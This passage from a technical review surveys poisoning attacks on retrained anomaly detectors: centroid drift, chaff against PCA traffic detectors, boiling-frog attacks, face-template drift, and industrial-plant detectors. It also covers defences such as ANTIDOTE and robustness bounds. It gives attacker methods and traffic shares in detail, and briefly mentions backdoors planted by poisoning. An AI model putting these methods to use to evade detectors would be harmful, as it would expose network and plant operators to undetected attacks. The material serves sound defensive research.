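With a fixed window, each new point replaces an old one, so the attacker's progress also depends on which point is removed. The simplest rule to analyse removes a copy of the current mean. The new centre is then c + (x − c)/n, and every poisoned point moves it by exactly 1/n of a radius. After i points the centre has moved i/n of a radius, with no slowdown.

Removing a random point gives the same result on average, because a randomly chosen point lies at the mean on average.

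The most natural rule, removing the oldest point, is worse. Kloft and Laskov note only that the attacker knows in advance which point will leave and can easily work out the best poison. But the attack is also faster, because the first n removals take away honest points from around the original centre, which helps push the mean towards the target. By the time the attacker has replaced the whole window, the centre has moved by about 1.72 radii instead of 1.

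From then on the window contains only poison, arranged in a line towards the target. The mean lies about halfway along the line, and the newest point can be one radius ahead of the mean, so the line is two radii long. Each further window of poison therefore moves the centre by about two radii. With a window of 1,000 points, moving the centre three radii takes about 1,670 points instead of 3,000.

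A more promising rule removes the training point nearest to the new one. A new poisoned point should then mostly replace earlier poison close by, which would barely move the mean. To get round this, the attacker considers, for each training point, the region of space closer to it than to any other training point. A new point anywhere in that region removes that training point. The attacker finds the position in each region that would move the mean furthest towards the target, then uses the best of these positions.

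Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack on 100 training points from a normal distribution, with between 2 and 100 measurements per point. They set the radius so that the detector flagged about one unpoisoned point in 1,000, added 500 poisoned points and averaged ten runs. The centre moved at a steady rate in every case, and it moved faster when each point had more measurements. It ended up about as far from its starting position as in a detector that keeps every point when there were few measurements, and even farther than under the rule that removes the mean when there were many.

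The rule fails in high dimensions because even the nearest training point is far away. If n training points divide the ball into n smaller balls of equal volume, each small ball has a radius of about n^(−1/d) times that of the large one, because volume in d dimensions grows with the dth power of the radius. A new point can lie roughly that far from the one it replaces.

| Measurements per point | Typical gap to the replaced point, as a share of the ball's radius (100 training points) |
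|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.95 |

With two measurements, a poisoned point replaces a close neighbour and achieves little, but with 100 it replaces a point almost a full radius away, which is as good for the attacker as replacing the mean. This argument is approximate and does not explain why the simulated attack did slightly better than that.

### An attacker with a limited share of the traffic

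The analysis so far assumes that every point arriving after the attack begins is poison. On a real network, honest traffic continues and pulls the centre back. Kloft and Laskov calculated the effect when each arriving point is poison with probability ν and honest otherwise. They measured distance from the honest centre in radii, used the rule that removes the mean, and assumed that the detector accepts every honest point.

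If the centre is at D, a poisoned point goes to D + 1, one radius ahead. An honest point lands at 0 on average, which is D behind. The expected change in the centre from one arrival is therefore

[ν × 1 − (1 − ν) × D]/n.

The poison's push stays the same as the ball moves, but the pull of the honest points grows with D. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement approaches

D = ν/(1 − ν)

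and never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. After i arrivals, the expected displacement is this limit multiplied by 1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ. A larger window delays the approach and reduces random variation around the expected path, but it does not change the limit.

| Attacker's share of arrivals, ν | Limit of the expected displacement, in radii | Arrivals needed to reach 95% of the limit, in windows |
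|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 9 | 30 |

In a simulation with 5% poison, a window of 100,000 points and honest data spread evenly over a disc, the centre followed the predicted curve closely for 500,000 arrivals.

However many times the detector is retrained, the poison can move its centre only a limited distance, and for a small share of poison that limit is hardly larger than the limit for a single round. If poison makes up 10% of one training set and sits on the edge of the original ball, the mean moves by 0.1 radii. The edge moves out by the same amount, so the next poison can sit 0.1 radii farther out and move the mean another 0.01, and so on. The total shift is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …, or about 0.111 radii.

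The centre is a plain mean, so the bound does not come from a robust estimator. It comes from the radius, which limits how hard any one point can pull the centre, and from the legitimate traffic, which pulls back harder the farther the centre moves. A median under the same retraining needs its own analysis, because its response to poison does not depend on distance in this way.

A shift that is small relative to the ball's radius can still be large relative to the variation in honest data. In the earlier example with 100 measurements, a ball that contains 99.9% of honest points has a radius of about 12.2. A 10% share of poison can move its centre by 0.111 radii, or 1.36, along a direction in which honest points have a standard deviation of 1. Like the distance filters, the ball does not detect poisoned points that all lie in the same direction.

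### When the detector rejects honest points

The assumption that the detector accepts every honest point cannot hold for the larger shares in the table. In the model, all honest points lie within one radius of the original centre. If the centre moved nine radii, the ball would contain no honest points, so none would pull the centre back.

The balance fails well before that. With honest data from a standard normal distribution, a radius of 3 and a very large window, a 10% share of poison makes the centre settle at 0.345. This is slightly more than the 0.333 that the theorem gives, because the detector discards a few honest points on the far side. As the share grows, it discards more of these points, which would have pulled the centre back most strongly. Once the share exceeds about 33%, the accepted honest points can no longer balance the poison, and the ball drifts out of the honest data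 altogether. The theorem would give a limit of about half a radius at that share.

An operator should notice such an attack, because the detector would flag more and more ordinary traffic. The ball's radius is fixed, so when the ball moves to include the target, it usually leaves some ordinary points outside. Poisoning the median and MAD, by contrast, made false alarms rarer because it widened the limits.

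Kloft and Laskov turn this into a defence. The operator tracks the share of honest points that the detector flags, and if it exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to its original centre, which is known to be safe. They prove that the expected displacement then satisfies

D ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)]/[(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

The proof accounts for two effects of discarding honest points. At most a fraction α of these points is discarded, so the pull back towards the original centre weakens by at most that fraction. The discarded points lie mostly on the side away from the target, so the average of the remaining points can shift towards the target, but by no more than α radii. The proof also requires the honest data to be symmetric along the attack direction, so that a reset does not favour the attacker.

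For a 10% share, the bound is 0.111 with no false alarms, 0.117 with false alarms limited to 0.5%, and 0.122 with false alarms limited to 1%. Allowing a few false alarms therefore weakens the guarantee very little.

In the one-dimensional example, the limit is stricter than this formula suggests. The detector's false-alarm rate starts at 0.27% and reaches 0.5% when the centre is at 0.40. An operator who could measure the rate exactly would stop any attack there, whatever the attacker's share, and the intrusion at 5 would stay well outside the ball. But this works only because some honest points lie near the edge. If all of them were close to the centre of a much larger ball, the attacker could move the ball some way without causing any false alarms.

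The defence also has practical drawbacks. The operator must identify which alarms are false and collect enough traffic to estimate a rate of a few in a thousand. Kloft and Laskov propose holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, and applying it only if the false alarm rate stays low. But a legitimate change in traffic also raises that rate, so the detector may stop learning just when it needs to adapt. An attacker could also send junk to trigger alarms and keep learning switched off, although their analysis does not cover such attacks.

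### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on requests to a web server at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Berlin. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days and drew 2,950 of them as normal data. The intrusions were 69 attacks based on 20 exploits from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained and scaled these descriptions to the same length.

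In the first experiment, the attacker controlled all incoming data. The detector had 250 training requests, a radius that produced 0.1% false alarms, and the rule that removes the nearest point. The attack succeeded for all 20 exploits, using poisoned requests equal to 2% to 35% of the training set, or roughly 5 to 88 requests. The centre moved at a steady rate, about half the theoretical rate for the rule that removes the mean.

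Part of the lost speed came from the difficulty of producing real requests. The best poison is a point in an abstract space, and finding the byte string closest to it is computationally hard. Kloft and Laskov approximated the point by joining pieces of ordinary requests. An attacker can put the joined text in a part of the request that the server ignores, but this makes the requests long, which may attract attention.

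To find out how much traffic an attacker would need in practice, they measured how far each exploit lay outside a ball fitted to 1,000 normal requests. To reach a target D radii outside the ball, the attacker must supply at least D/(1 + D) of the traffic.

| Exploit | Distance outside the ball, in radii | Share of traffic needed |
|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin (nearest) | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
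| Pajax | 0.107 | 9.7% |
| HTTP tunnel | 0.160 | 13.8% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV (farthest) | 0.179 | 15.2% |

Fifteen of the 20 exploits required between 13% and 15.2% of the traffic. Simulated attacks that mixed honest and poisoned requests agreed well with these figures. For the farthest exploit, the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. For the nearest, it succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%.

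None of the exploits was more than 0.18 radii outside the ball, so a detector that kept all its data would have been almost as easy to poison as one with a fixed window. With a starting set of 1,000 requests, an attacker would need 198 poisoned requests instead of 180. The exponential bound makes a large difference only for distant targets, and this dataset had none. The scaling may be part of the reason, since it limits how far apart any two requests can be.

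How hard it is for an attacker to supply 15% of the traffic depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov argue that it would be impractical on a very busy one, but on a quiet server it may take only a few requests a minute. The attacker's share can also change during the day. An attacker who sends 100 requests an hour supplies 10% of the traffic when there are 900 legitimate requests an hour, but 20% at night when there are 400. If the night spans several windows of data, that share is enough for every exploit in the table.

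Kloft and Laskov also measured how much the false alarm rate rose when attackers supplied different shares of the traffic, and concluded that 0.5% was a workable limit for it. They estimated the rate on 500 requests held out of training, of which 0.5% is two or three. A real operator would therefore need far more data to tell a slow attack from chance.

### The same drift in face recognition and label poisoning

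Face recognition systems that update themselves have a similar weakness. A phone stores a template of its owner's face and adds new images that match it well enough, to keep up with changes such as a new beard. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) presents an attack that moves the template towards an intruder's face through a series of intermediate images. The intruder needs access to the camera and one picture of the owner, but does not need to know the stored template. The owner can still log in afterwards, so they have no reason to enrol again.

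The attack succeeded in more than 70% of cases with fewer than ten images when the attacker knew which neural network the system used, and in about 15% when the attacker had to prepare the images on other networks. A template contains far fewer examples than a traffic detector's window, which helps explain why so few images were enough.

In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) found a similar balance for attackers who alter the labels in a stream of training data. Their attacker weighs progress towards a chosen model against the size of the changes, which carry a penalty C. A linear model that learns from very large batches settles at 1/(1 + C) of the way from the correct model to the attacker's. If the attacker wants every label reversed, accuracy stays perfect as C falls until the model is halfway, at C = 1, and then drops to zero. A model that updates after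 every example is easier to move. At C = 1, an attacker who plans only one step ahead can move it three quarters of the way on average.

These attacks can be detected because poisoned updates all move a face template towards the intruder, while genuine updates tend to move it in different directions. Lovisotto and colleagues built a detector that compares the directions of successive updates, and it caught more than 99% of attacks after two images. Some genuine changes, such as ageing or a growing beard, also move the template steadily in one direction. When the threshold was set to make the two error rates equal, the detector missed between 7% and 14% of poisoned updates and rejected the same share of genuine ones.

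## Slow poisoning of network traffic detectors

The detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed learns only a centre. Detectors for large networks usually also learn how traffic varies, because links that carry the same traffic get busy at the same time. An attacker can poison what the detector learns about this variation too. The limits on how far a centre can move do not apply to this kind of poisoning, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

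### Principal component analysis as a detector

A backbone network connects a few large hubs, and the route from one hub to another may cross several links. An operator can easily count the traffic on each link, but usually not on each route. This helps an attacker hide a denial-of-service attack, a flood of junk traffic meant to overload a victim's server, because the flood uses one route but mixes with traffic from many others on every link.

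In 2004, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed finding such floods with principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the main directions in which a set of points varies.

1. The operator records the traffic on every link in five-minute time slots. With 54 link counts, each slot becomes a point in 54-dimensional space.
2. The detector subtracts the mean of the training data and finds the direction in which the points vary most. It then looks for the direction of greatest variance at right angles to that one, and continues until it has a set number of directions.
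3. It splits each new point into a part that lies along these directions and a remainder, called the residual.
4. It raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a limit.

On Abilene, a backbone network for American universities, four directions captured most of the variation in traffic because a few busy routes dominated it. A flood on another route lies mostly outside those directions and leaves a large residual.

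The spectral filter treats a direction with too much variance as a sign of poison, but the PCA detector treats the directions of greatest variance as normal. An attacker can therefore hide a flood on a route by making that route's traffic vary enough.

### How chaff hides a later flood

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, a team from Berkeley and Intel, exploited this weakness in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). Their attacker controls one hub and sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the route of the planned flood solely to influence the detector's training.

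Suppose a detector keeps four directions, along which honest traffic has standard deviations of 20, 10, 5 and 3. In every other direction, including that of the target route, the standard deviation is 1. A flood of 50 units on this route leaves a residual of 50, and the detector flags it. Now suppose the attacker adds 6 units of chaff to the route in a random half of the time slots during the training week. The chaff has a variance of 9, so the variance along the route rises from 1 to 10. The weakest of the four directions has a variance of only 9, so the detector replaces it with the target route. A flood on the route now leaves no residual, whatever its size.

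Real routes share links, so chaff usually turns the detector's directions gradually towards the target route. As they turn, the residual of a flood shrinks, and the attacker needs enough chaff to bring that residual below the alarm limit.

The timing of the chaff matters as much as its volume. If chaff averages m units per time slot but the attacker sends it in only a share p of the slots, its variance is

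m²(1 − p)/p.

Sending 6 units of chaff in half of the slots gives an average of 3 units per slot and a variance of 9. The attacker could get the same variance by sending 10 units in a tenth of the slots, which averages only 1 unit per slot. The attacker therefore needs less chaff against a detector that measures variance if it is sent in a few large bursts.

### Attacks on one week of Abilene traffic

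*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a fuller study that also introduced a defence, tested the attack on traffic from the Abilene network in August 2004. Abilene had 12 hubs and therefore 144 routes, counting those that start and end at the same hub. The researchers trained the detector on one week of poisoned traffic, or 2,016 time slots. They then simulated a flood on every route in every slot of the following week, about 290,000 floods in all, and counted how many the detector missed. They poisoned each route in a separate run.

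| Attacker | What the attacker knows | How the attacker sends chaff | Floods missed with 10% chaff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Nothing about the traffic | A fixed amount in random time slots | Less than 28% |
| Locally informed | Current traffic on the link where the chaff enters | Only when that link is busier than usual, and more the busier it is | 28% |
| Globally informed | Traffic on every link, including future traffic | In amounts calculated to make the target route vary as much as possible | 38% |

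Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. The 10% is the average increase in traffic on the links along the target route, so the chaff is a much smaller share of traffic on the whole network. In their 2008 experiments, Rubinstein and colleagues had found slightly weaker effects for the locally informed attacker. Adding 4% chaff doubled the misses from 4% to 8%, and adding 10% raised them to 24%.

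The locally informed attacker is the most realistic threat. Many networks publish or record the load on their links, and an intruder who controls a hub can measure it directly. The globally informed attack assumes knowledge of all future traffic, which no attacker could have, but it shows roughly how much better a perfectly informed attacker could do. This attacker could add chaff to any link, but the calculated attack added it only to links on the target route. With 30% chaff, the detector missed about 90% of the floods, though that much added traffic might attract attention.

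Changing the alarm limit does not repair the poisoned detector. With 20% chaff from the locally informed attacker, the trade-off between missed floods and false alarms was close to that of random guessing at any limit. Keeping more than four directions did not help either.

These figures depend on the test conditions. The researchers chose weeks in which PCA worked well, so the starting rate of 3.67% is favourably low. All the simulated floods were also the same size. Even without poison, the detector was weak on two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, because its normal directions already ran close to them. Poisoning let the attacker choose from many other routes.

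### Boiling-frog attacks over several weeks

An operator might notice if a group of links suddenly became 10% busier, so a more patient attacker can start with a little chaff and add more each week. Rubinstein and colleagues called this the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale of a frog that stays in a pot because the water heats up slowly.

In the experiments, the detector used self-filtered retraining each week on only the previous week's traffic. The locally informed attacker used chaff to increase the traffic on the target links by a fixed percentage each week, then stopped sending chaff and launched the flood.

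The researchers ran these attacks on simulated traffic because Abilene's real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector often worked poorly from one week to the next, even without poison. The simulation gave each route fixed daily and weekly cycles, random noise and occasional harmless surges. This made the detector's task easier than on a real network, because there was no natural change in the traffic to hide the attack.

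With 5% weekly growth, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks. With 15% growth, it missed more than 70%. Even with 2% growth, it missed more than half after ten weeks.

Self-filtering hardly slowed these attacks. At growth rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, the detector discarded only about 5% of the chaff each week. At 15% it discarded much more at first, but a month of training on the remaining chaff brought the share down to the same level.

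Gradual poisoning saves the attacker little traffic. Traffic growth of 5% a week adds up to about 16% after three weeks, while a single week of poisoning needed about 18% to reach the same 50% miss rate. The comparison is rough because the single-week attack used real data. The slow attack's advantage is that no week looks much busier than the one before. Kloft and Laskov's limit for a mixed stream of honest and poisoned data does not apply here, even as an analogy, because it assumes a constant share of poison and this attacker sends more every week.

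### How ANTIDOTE replaces the variance

Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a defence, ANTIDOTE, that keeps the structure of the PCA detector but changes how it estimates the centre, the main directions and the alarm limit.

It uses the geometric median instead of the mean as the centre, and looks for the directions in which the data have the greatest MAD instead of the greatest variance, which PCA uses. In the example above, 30 units of chaff in a tenth of the slots would raise the variance along the target route from 1 to 82. The rescaled MAD would rise only from 1 to 1.145. The weakest normal direction has a rescaled MAD of 3, so the route would stay outside the normal directions.

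No quick method is known for finding the direction of greatest MAD exactly, so ANTIDOTE uses an approximation called PCA-Grid, which Croux and colleagues published in 2007. PCA-Grid starts from one direction, tries a range of angles between it and each of the measurement axes, and keeps the direction with the largest MAD. It then repeats the search over a narrower range. After choosing a direction, it removes the variation along that direction from the data and searches for the next.

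The original alarm limit assumes that residuals follow a normal distribution, but the researchers found that the residuals had longer tails. ANTIDOTE therefore fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. It estimates its centre and spread from the median and MAD of the squared residuals, so a few large residuals cannot raise the limit much.

At every level of locally informed chaff, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as ordinary PCA, though with 10% chaff about one flood in seven would still get past it. ANTIDOTE performed slightly worse than PCA overall on clean data, but better with only 5% chaff. At 10% it did better on most of the 144 routes, and on the few where PCA was ahead, both detectors worked well.

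### ANTIDOTE over many weeks

The boiling-frog experiments separated the two detectors more clearly than the single-week attacks did.

| Weekly growth in traffic on the target links | Floods missed by ordinary PCA | Floods missed by ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | More than 50% after ten weeks | Less than 20% after ten weeks |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | Peak within a few weeks, then decline |
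| 15% | More than 70% after three weeks | Peak within a few weeks, then decline |

With growth of 1% a week, ANTIDOTE also missed less than 20% of floods after ten weeks.

Increasing the chaff faster always helped the attacker against ordinary PCA. Against ANTIDOTE, fast growth began to fail after a few weeks because the chaff grew faster than the range of traffic the detector accepted as normal. ANTIDOTE flagged more of the chaff each week and left it out of the next training set, so later chaff had less and less effect. PCA, by contrast, discarded a shrinking share of the chaff during the fastest attack.

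The slower attacks avoided most of this filtering. With growth of 1% or 2%, ANTIDOTE discarded only about 9% of the chaff each week, and the misses rose slowly before appearing to level off. The experiments lasted about 20 weeks, so they give some reason to think the damage is limited but do not prove it. A longer or better-planned attack might do more damage than they suggest.

The attacker in these tests also followed a fixed schedule. A reactive attacker would watch for signs that the detector was rejecting chaff, then hold or reduce the volume until the detector had caught up. The decline at 5% and 15% growth shows that ANTIDOTE can defeat an impatient attacker who never adjusts.

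### A small share of traffic in half of the time slots

Random chaff was as effective against ANTIDOTE as against ordinary PCA, but its effect was small compared with that of the two better-informed attacks on PCA.

The random scheme adds a fixed amount of chaff in about half of the time slots. If that amount is 20% of a link's usual traffic, the average traffic rises by only 10%, but the attacker has altered half of the training points. The MAD's breakdown point of 50% is a share of the points, so the guarantee for robust estimators is of no use against this attack, however small the attacker's share of the traffic.

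The table shows the effect on a single route where honest traffic has a standard deviation of 1. The chaff averages 3 units per time slot in every row, and only its timing changes.

| Share of time slots with chaff | Chaff in each of those slots | Standard deviation | Rescaled MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chaff | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 60 | 13.1 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 30 | 9.1 | 1.15 |
| 25% | 12 | 5.3 | 1.57 |
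| 50% | 6 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Rare bursts inflate the standard deviation but barely affect the MAD. When the attacker spreads the same traffic over half of the slots, the MAD rises to 4.4, more than the standard deviation does. The data on that route then form two equal groups 6 units apart, with the median between them. No robust estimator can identify the legitimate group from these data alone.

To apply a robust estimator's guarantee to traffic, an operator must therefore estimate how many time slots an attacker can touch. An attacker who can send packets at any time may be able to touch all of them. The volume of traffic the attacker can generate still limits the size of each change, but the contamination share does not reflect this limit.

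### An attack designed for a different detector

Globally informed chaff was the most damaging of the three attacks against PCA but the least effective against ANTIDOTE. Rubinstein and colleagues had optimized it to defeat PCA by making the target route vary as much as possible, but nobody had optimized an attack to raise the MAD.

This makes the comparison between the detectors less even than it looks. PCA faced an attack close to the worst its designers could devise, while ANTIDOTE faced attacks designed for a different problem. The researchers acknowledged this and left the worst attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question. They doubted that any attack could ruin the detector completely, because it uses robust estimators. That is reasonable if an attacker can alter only a small share of the time slots, but random chaff already alters half of them.

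*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) shows how much an attacker can gain by tailoring the poison to a defence. The models under attack predict how a simulated robot's surroundings will respond to its actions. The defence adds up small prediction errors over time, so it can catch a run of slightly odd data that would pass if it judged each point separately. On a pushing task, it caught 40% of poisoned sequences at a false alarm rate of 6% when the attacker cared little about stealth. When the attacker gave more weight to stealth, the errors came to resemble those of clean data and the defence became less able to detect the poison. The same could happen to ANTIDOTE, although robots and network traffic are too different for the figures to carry over.

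### Small lies in network coordinates

Slow poisoning also defeats systems that check each incoming report and have no separate training phase. A network coordinate system predicts how long a message will take between two computers that have never been in contact. It gives every computer a position in an imaginary space where distance represents delay. The file-sharing program Vuze used such a system. Computers adjust their positions based on what others report, so a dishonest participant can distort the map.

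In 2007, two research groups proposed outlier tests to reject dishonest reports in network coordinate systems. Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues got past these tests with a slow attack, which they presented at a conference in 2009 and described in *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (2012). It disrupted the systems more than the cruder attacks the tests were meant to stop. The researchers concluded that outlier detection alone cannot secure network coordinates.

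As with self-filtered retraining, the tests limit the size of each falsification but not the total. ANTIDOTE did better in the weekly experiments because it combined filtering with an estimate that responds less to the poison that gets through.

### Neural detectors in industrial plants

Industrial control systems run physical processes such as water treatment. Many detectors for these systems use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short sequence of sensor readings into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the original from them. A reading that the network reconstructs badly triggers an alarm. PCA works similarly, but it describes each point by its position along a few straight lines and flags points that this description fits poorly.

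Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, were the first to try slow poisoning on such a detector. They used data from a small water treatment plant built for research at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. In a typical attack on the plant, someone makes a level sensor report a nearly empty tank, so the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. The poisoner controlled one sensor and knew every detail of the detector, which retrained only on readings that had raised no alarm.

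Kravchik and Shabtai tried two ways of choosing the poison. The simpler one moves false readings from normal values towards the planned attack, taking the largest steps that raise no alarm. The other works backwards through the network's training to calculate which change in the poison would help the attack most.

Kravchik and Shabtai selected ten attacks from the plant's records, and neither method could hide any of them at full strength. Weakened versions of four attacks went undetected, one of them without any poison because the detector's error was already below the alarm limit. For the other three, adding two related signals to the model, such as the state of a valve and a pump, stopped the poisoning. They suggested that physics protects these detectors. Water level, inflow and pump activity depend on one another, so a false level reading conflicts with signals the attacker does not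 control.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), which they wrote with Battista Biggio and released that December, contradicted this conclusion. They simulated seven of the ten attacks, and the simpler method hid six of them whether the network examined 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings at a time. It needed between 1 and 39 poisoned samples, each a long sequence of readings. Once the researchers had halved the alarm limit, the seventh attack, a gradual fall in a reported water level, succeeded only with the shortest sequences. Two attacks that the extra signals had blocked in the first study now succeeded even though the model used the same four signals.

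Part of the reversal may come from a change in the attacks. The plant's records contain the false readings but not the true ones, so for the later study the researchers created each attack by altering normal data. In one recorded attack, the level sensor had reached 1.81 on a scale where normal readings run from 0 to 1. The later network could not produce a value above 1.5, so its output would have differed from the recorded reading by at least 0.31, which exceeds the alarm limit of 0.2. No amount of poison could have hidden that attack, but the simulated version raised the reading by less. The cap on the network's output therefore provides a limited defence against extreme false readings.

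### Poisoning a plant that reacts

Poisoned readings in a working plant can change later readings, which cannot happen in recorded data. If a sensor falsely reports too much flow, the controller closes a valve, and other readings change. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, tested this on a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. They designed four attacks that would force the plant to shut down some time after the false readings began.

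Poisoning was harder here because the controllers' reactions set off alarms in signals that the attacker had not touched, and the poison could shut the plant down too early. The researchers had to train one model to predict how the plant would respond to each false reading and another to predict shutdowns. The more elaborate method of choosing poison was too slow and erratic to use.

With these additions, the attacker succeeded in all four cases, using 4 to 11 poisoned samples. Three of the attacks then raised no alarms, although without poison they had raised between 73 and 276. In the fourth, the number of alarms fell from 349 to 71, and those 71 came just before the shutdown, too late to help the operator.

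These results assume an attacker with exceptional knowledge. Kravchik and colleagues calculated poison for an autoencoder and used it on a different type of neural network. It failed in all 70 settings they tried, although it reduced the network's errors on the planned attack. Larger attacks could also take a lot of poison. In one test with artificial signals, the attacker needed 106 samples, about ten times as much data as the original training set. An operator may notice such a long campaign, or the process may change in the meantime and spoil it.

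The researchers tested three countermeasures. A lower alarm limit and longer sequences both forced the attacker to use more poison, and sometimes made the attack impossible. On the water plant, the operator could lower the limit from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms, and longer sequences reduced overall detection performance by only 2 to 4%. The third countermeasure ran two detectors together, one for short sequences and one for longer sequences, and either could raise the alarm. For one artificial attack, the attacker needed 8 samples to fool the short-sequence detector alone, 5 to fool the longer-sequence detector alone and 62 to fool both.

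### Tests from 2026

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors on data from the same Singapore water plant. They contaminated the training data once, with no repeated retraining, mostly by adding readings from real attacks as if they were normal. The contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training set. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1.

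| Detector | F1 score with clean training data | Largest drop after contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences of readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Robust covariance, estimated from the most tightly grouped data | 0.726 | 0.126 |

Ordinary PCA held up better than the robust method, but against a different kind of poison from that in the Abilene results. Ozbek and colleagues picked attack readings at random or chose those nearest the centre of the clean data, and neither way of choosing is designed to turn PCA's directions towards a target. They also set every alarm limit with clean, labelled examples that included attacks, which an operator with poisoned data would not have. Their results show that PCA tolerates carelessly mixed data from this plant, but do not weaken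 the evidence that well-chosen chaff can defeat it.

The results for autoencoders differ from those of the earlier studies. Adding just 1% of attack readings cut the sequence autoencoder's score from 0.88 to 0.44. The earlier studies excluded flagged readings from training, which forced the attacker to advance in small steps. Here the attack readings entered the training set unfiltered. Much of the resistance that Kravchik and Shabtai first observed may therefore have come from filtering the training data, and an operator who trains on an unchecked archive would lose it.

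The local outlier factor lost even more, in line with Bhargava's finding that a little poison around a target is enough to fool it. The test design probably made the drop larger, because Ozbek and colleagues split this detector's readings at random. An attack reading in the training data could therefore come from a moment just before or after one in the test data. A detector that looks for close neighbours would find this near copy and accept the test reading as normal.

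Attackers may need much less poison against newer traffic detectors than they did against PCA. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in neural intrusion detectors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data. The detectors still performed almost normally on clean traffic. This figure is not directly comparable with the 10% of chaff on Abilene, because a backdoor only lets through traffic that carries its trigger. It is consistent with the earlier results for language models.

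How long the poison lasts also depends on how long the detector keeps old data. The PCA detector in the boiling-frog experiments trained only on the latest week, so the chaff would disappear from its training data soon after the attacker stopped sending it. Some newer detectors store old examples and retrain on them at every update so that they can still recognize earlier kinds of traffic. Once poison is in this store, the attacker does not have to keep sending it. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that a single corrupted example in the store can affect every later update.

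## When a one-round bound survives repeated retraining

Experiments like those on ANTIDOTE cannot show that the damage stays limited forever. For a single robust estimate, such as the median, a short argument gives a bound that holds for any number of rounds if four conditions are met.

1. In each round, the detector computes its estimate from new data alone and carries nothing over.
2. Poison makes up at most a share ε of each round's data.
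3. The detector trains on all the honest data and discards none of it.
4. The honest distribution stays the same.

Under these conditions, nothing the attacker did in earlier rounds affects the current estimate, so each round is a separate one-round problem. The maximum bias b(ε) covers every distribution an attacker could choose, including one chosen after studying all the earlier rounds, so a reactive attacker has no advantage over a blind one. With 10% poison, the median of normal data therefore stays within 0.14 standard deviations of the honest centre in week 500, as in week 1, and the detector's upper limit never passes 3.57.

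These figures assume large rounds. In smaller ones, chance errors sometimes favour the attacker, and the worst of these errors tends to grow with the number of rounds. The growth is very slow, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds. With 10,000 points per round, the worst chance error in 1,000 rounds adds a little under 0.05 to the median's 0.14.

### Conclusions carried over from earlier rounds

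Keeping old data does not in itself break the bound. If poison makes up at most 10% of every week's data, it also makes up at most 10% of a whole year's data, so the year's median has the same maximum bias as each week's. The bound can fail when a detector reuses a result computed from early data.

*Robust Online and Distributed Mean Estimation Under Adversarial Data Corruption* (Yao and Sundaram, 2022) compares two versions of a trimmed mean, an estimator that replaces any value beyond an upper or lower threshold with the threshold itself, then averages. One version sets the thresholds from an initial batch and never changes them. Its error settles at a level that depends on that batch, however much data arrives later, so the batch has to be large. The other version recomputes the thresholds from all the data so far, and its early errors fade.

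Both guarantees hold for a stream of any length, but they are loose. For the version with updated thresholds, the long-run error is at most σ/(2√ε), where σ is the standard deviation of the honest data and ε is the fraction of data that is poisoned. This limit is 2.2 standard deviations at 5% poison and 5 at 1%. The bound shows that the error cannot grow forever, but it is unlikely to be close to the real error because it gets weaker as poison gets rarer.

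Other guarantees weaken with every round because each round builds on the result of the last. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, adjust a language model through a series of comparisons, in which a majority of s votes decides between two versions of the model. If an attacker can change m votes in each of b rounds, the probability that the final model differs from the unpoisoned one is at most

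b(2m + 1)/√(2πs).

With a million votes and one corrupted vote per round, the bound is 12% after 100 rounds. After 836 rounds it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound grows linearly because it adds up the worst case for every round, so the real risk may grow more slowly.

### Small biases that add up

Training a neural network on many machines shows how a bounded error in each round can become a large error in the result. A server sends the current model to a group of workers. Each worker uses its own data to compute a gradient, which indicates how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error. The server combines the gradients, adjusts the model slightly and starts the next round. The workers compute new gradients each round, but they start from the model that the previous round produced.

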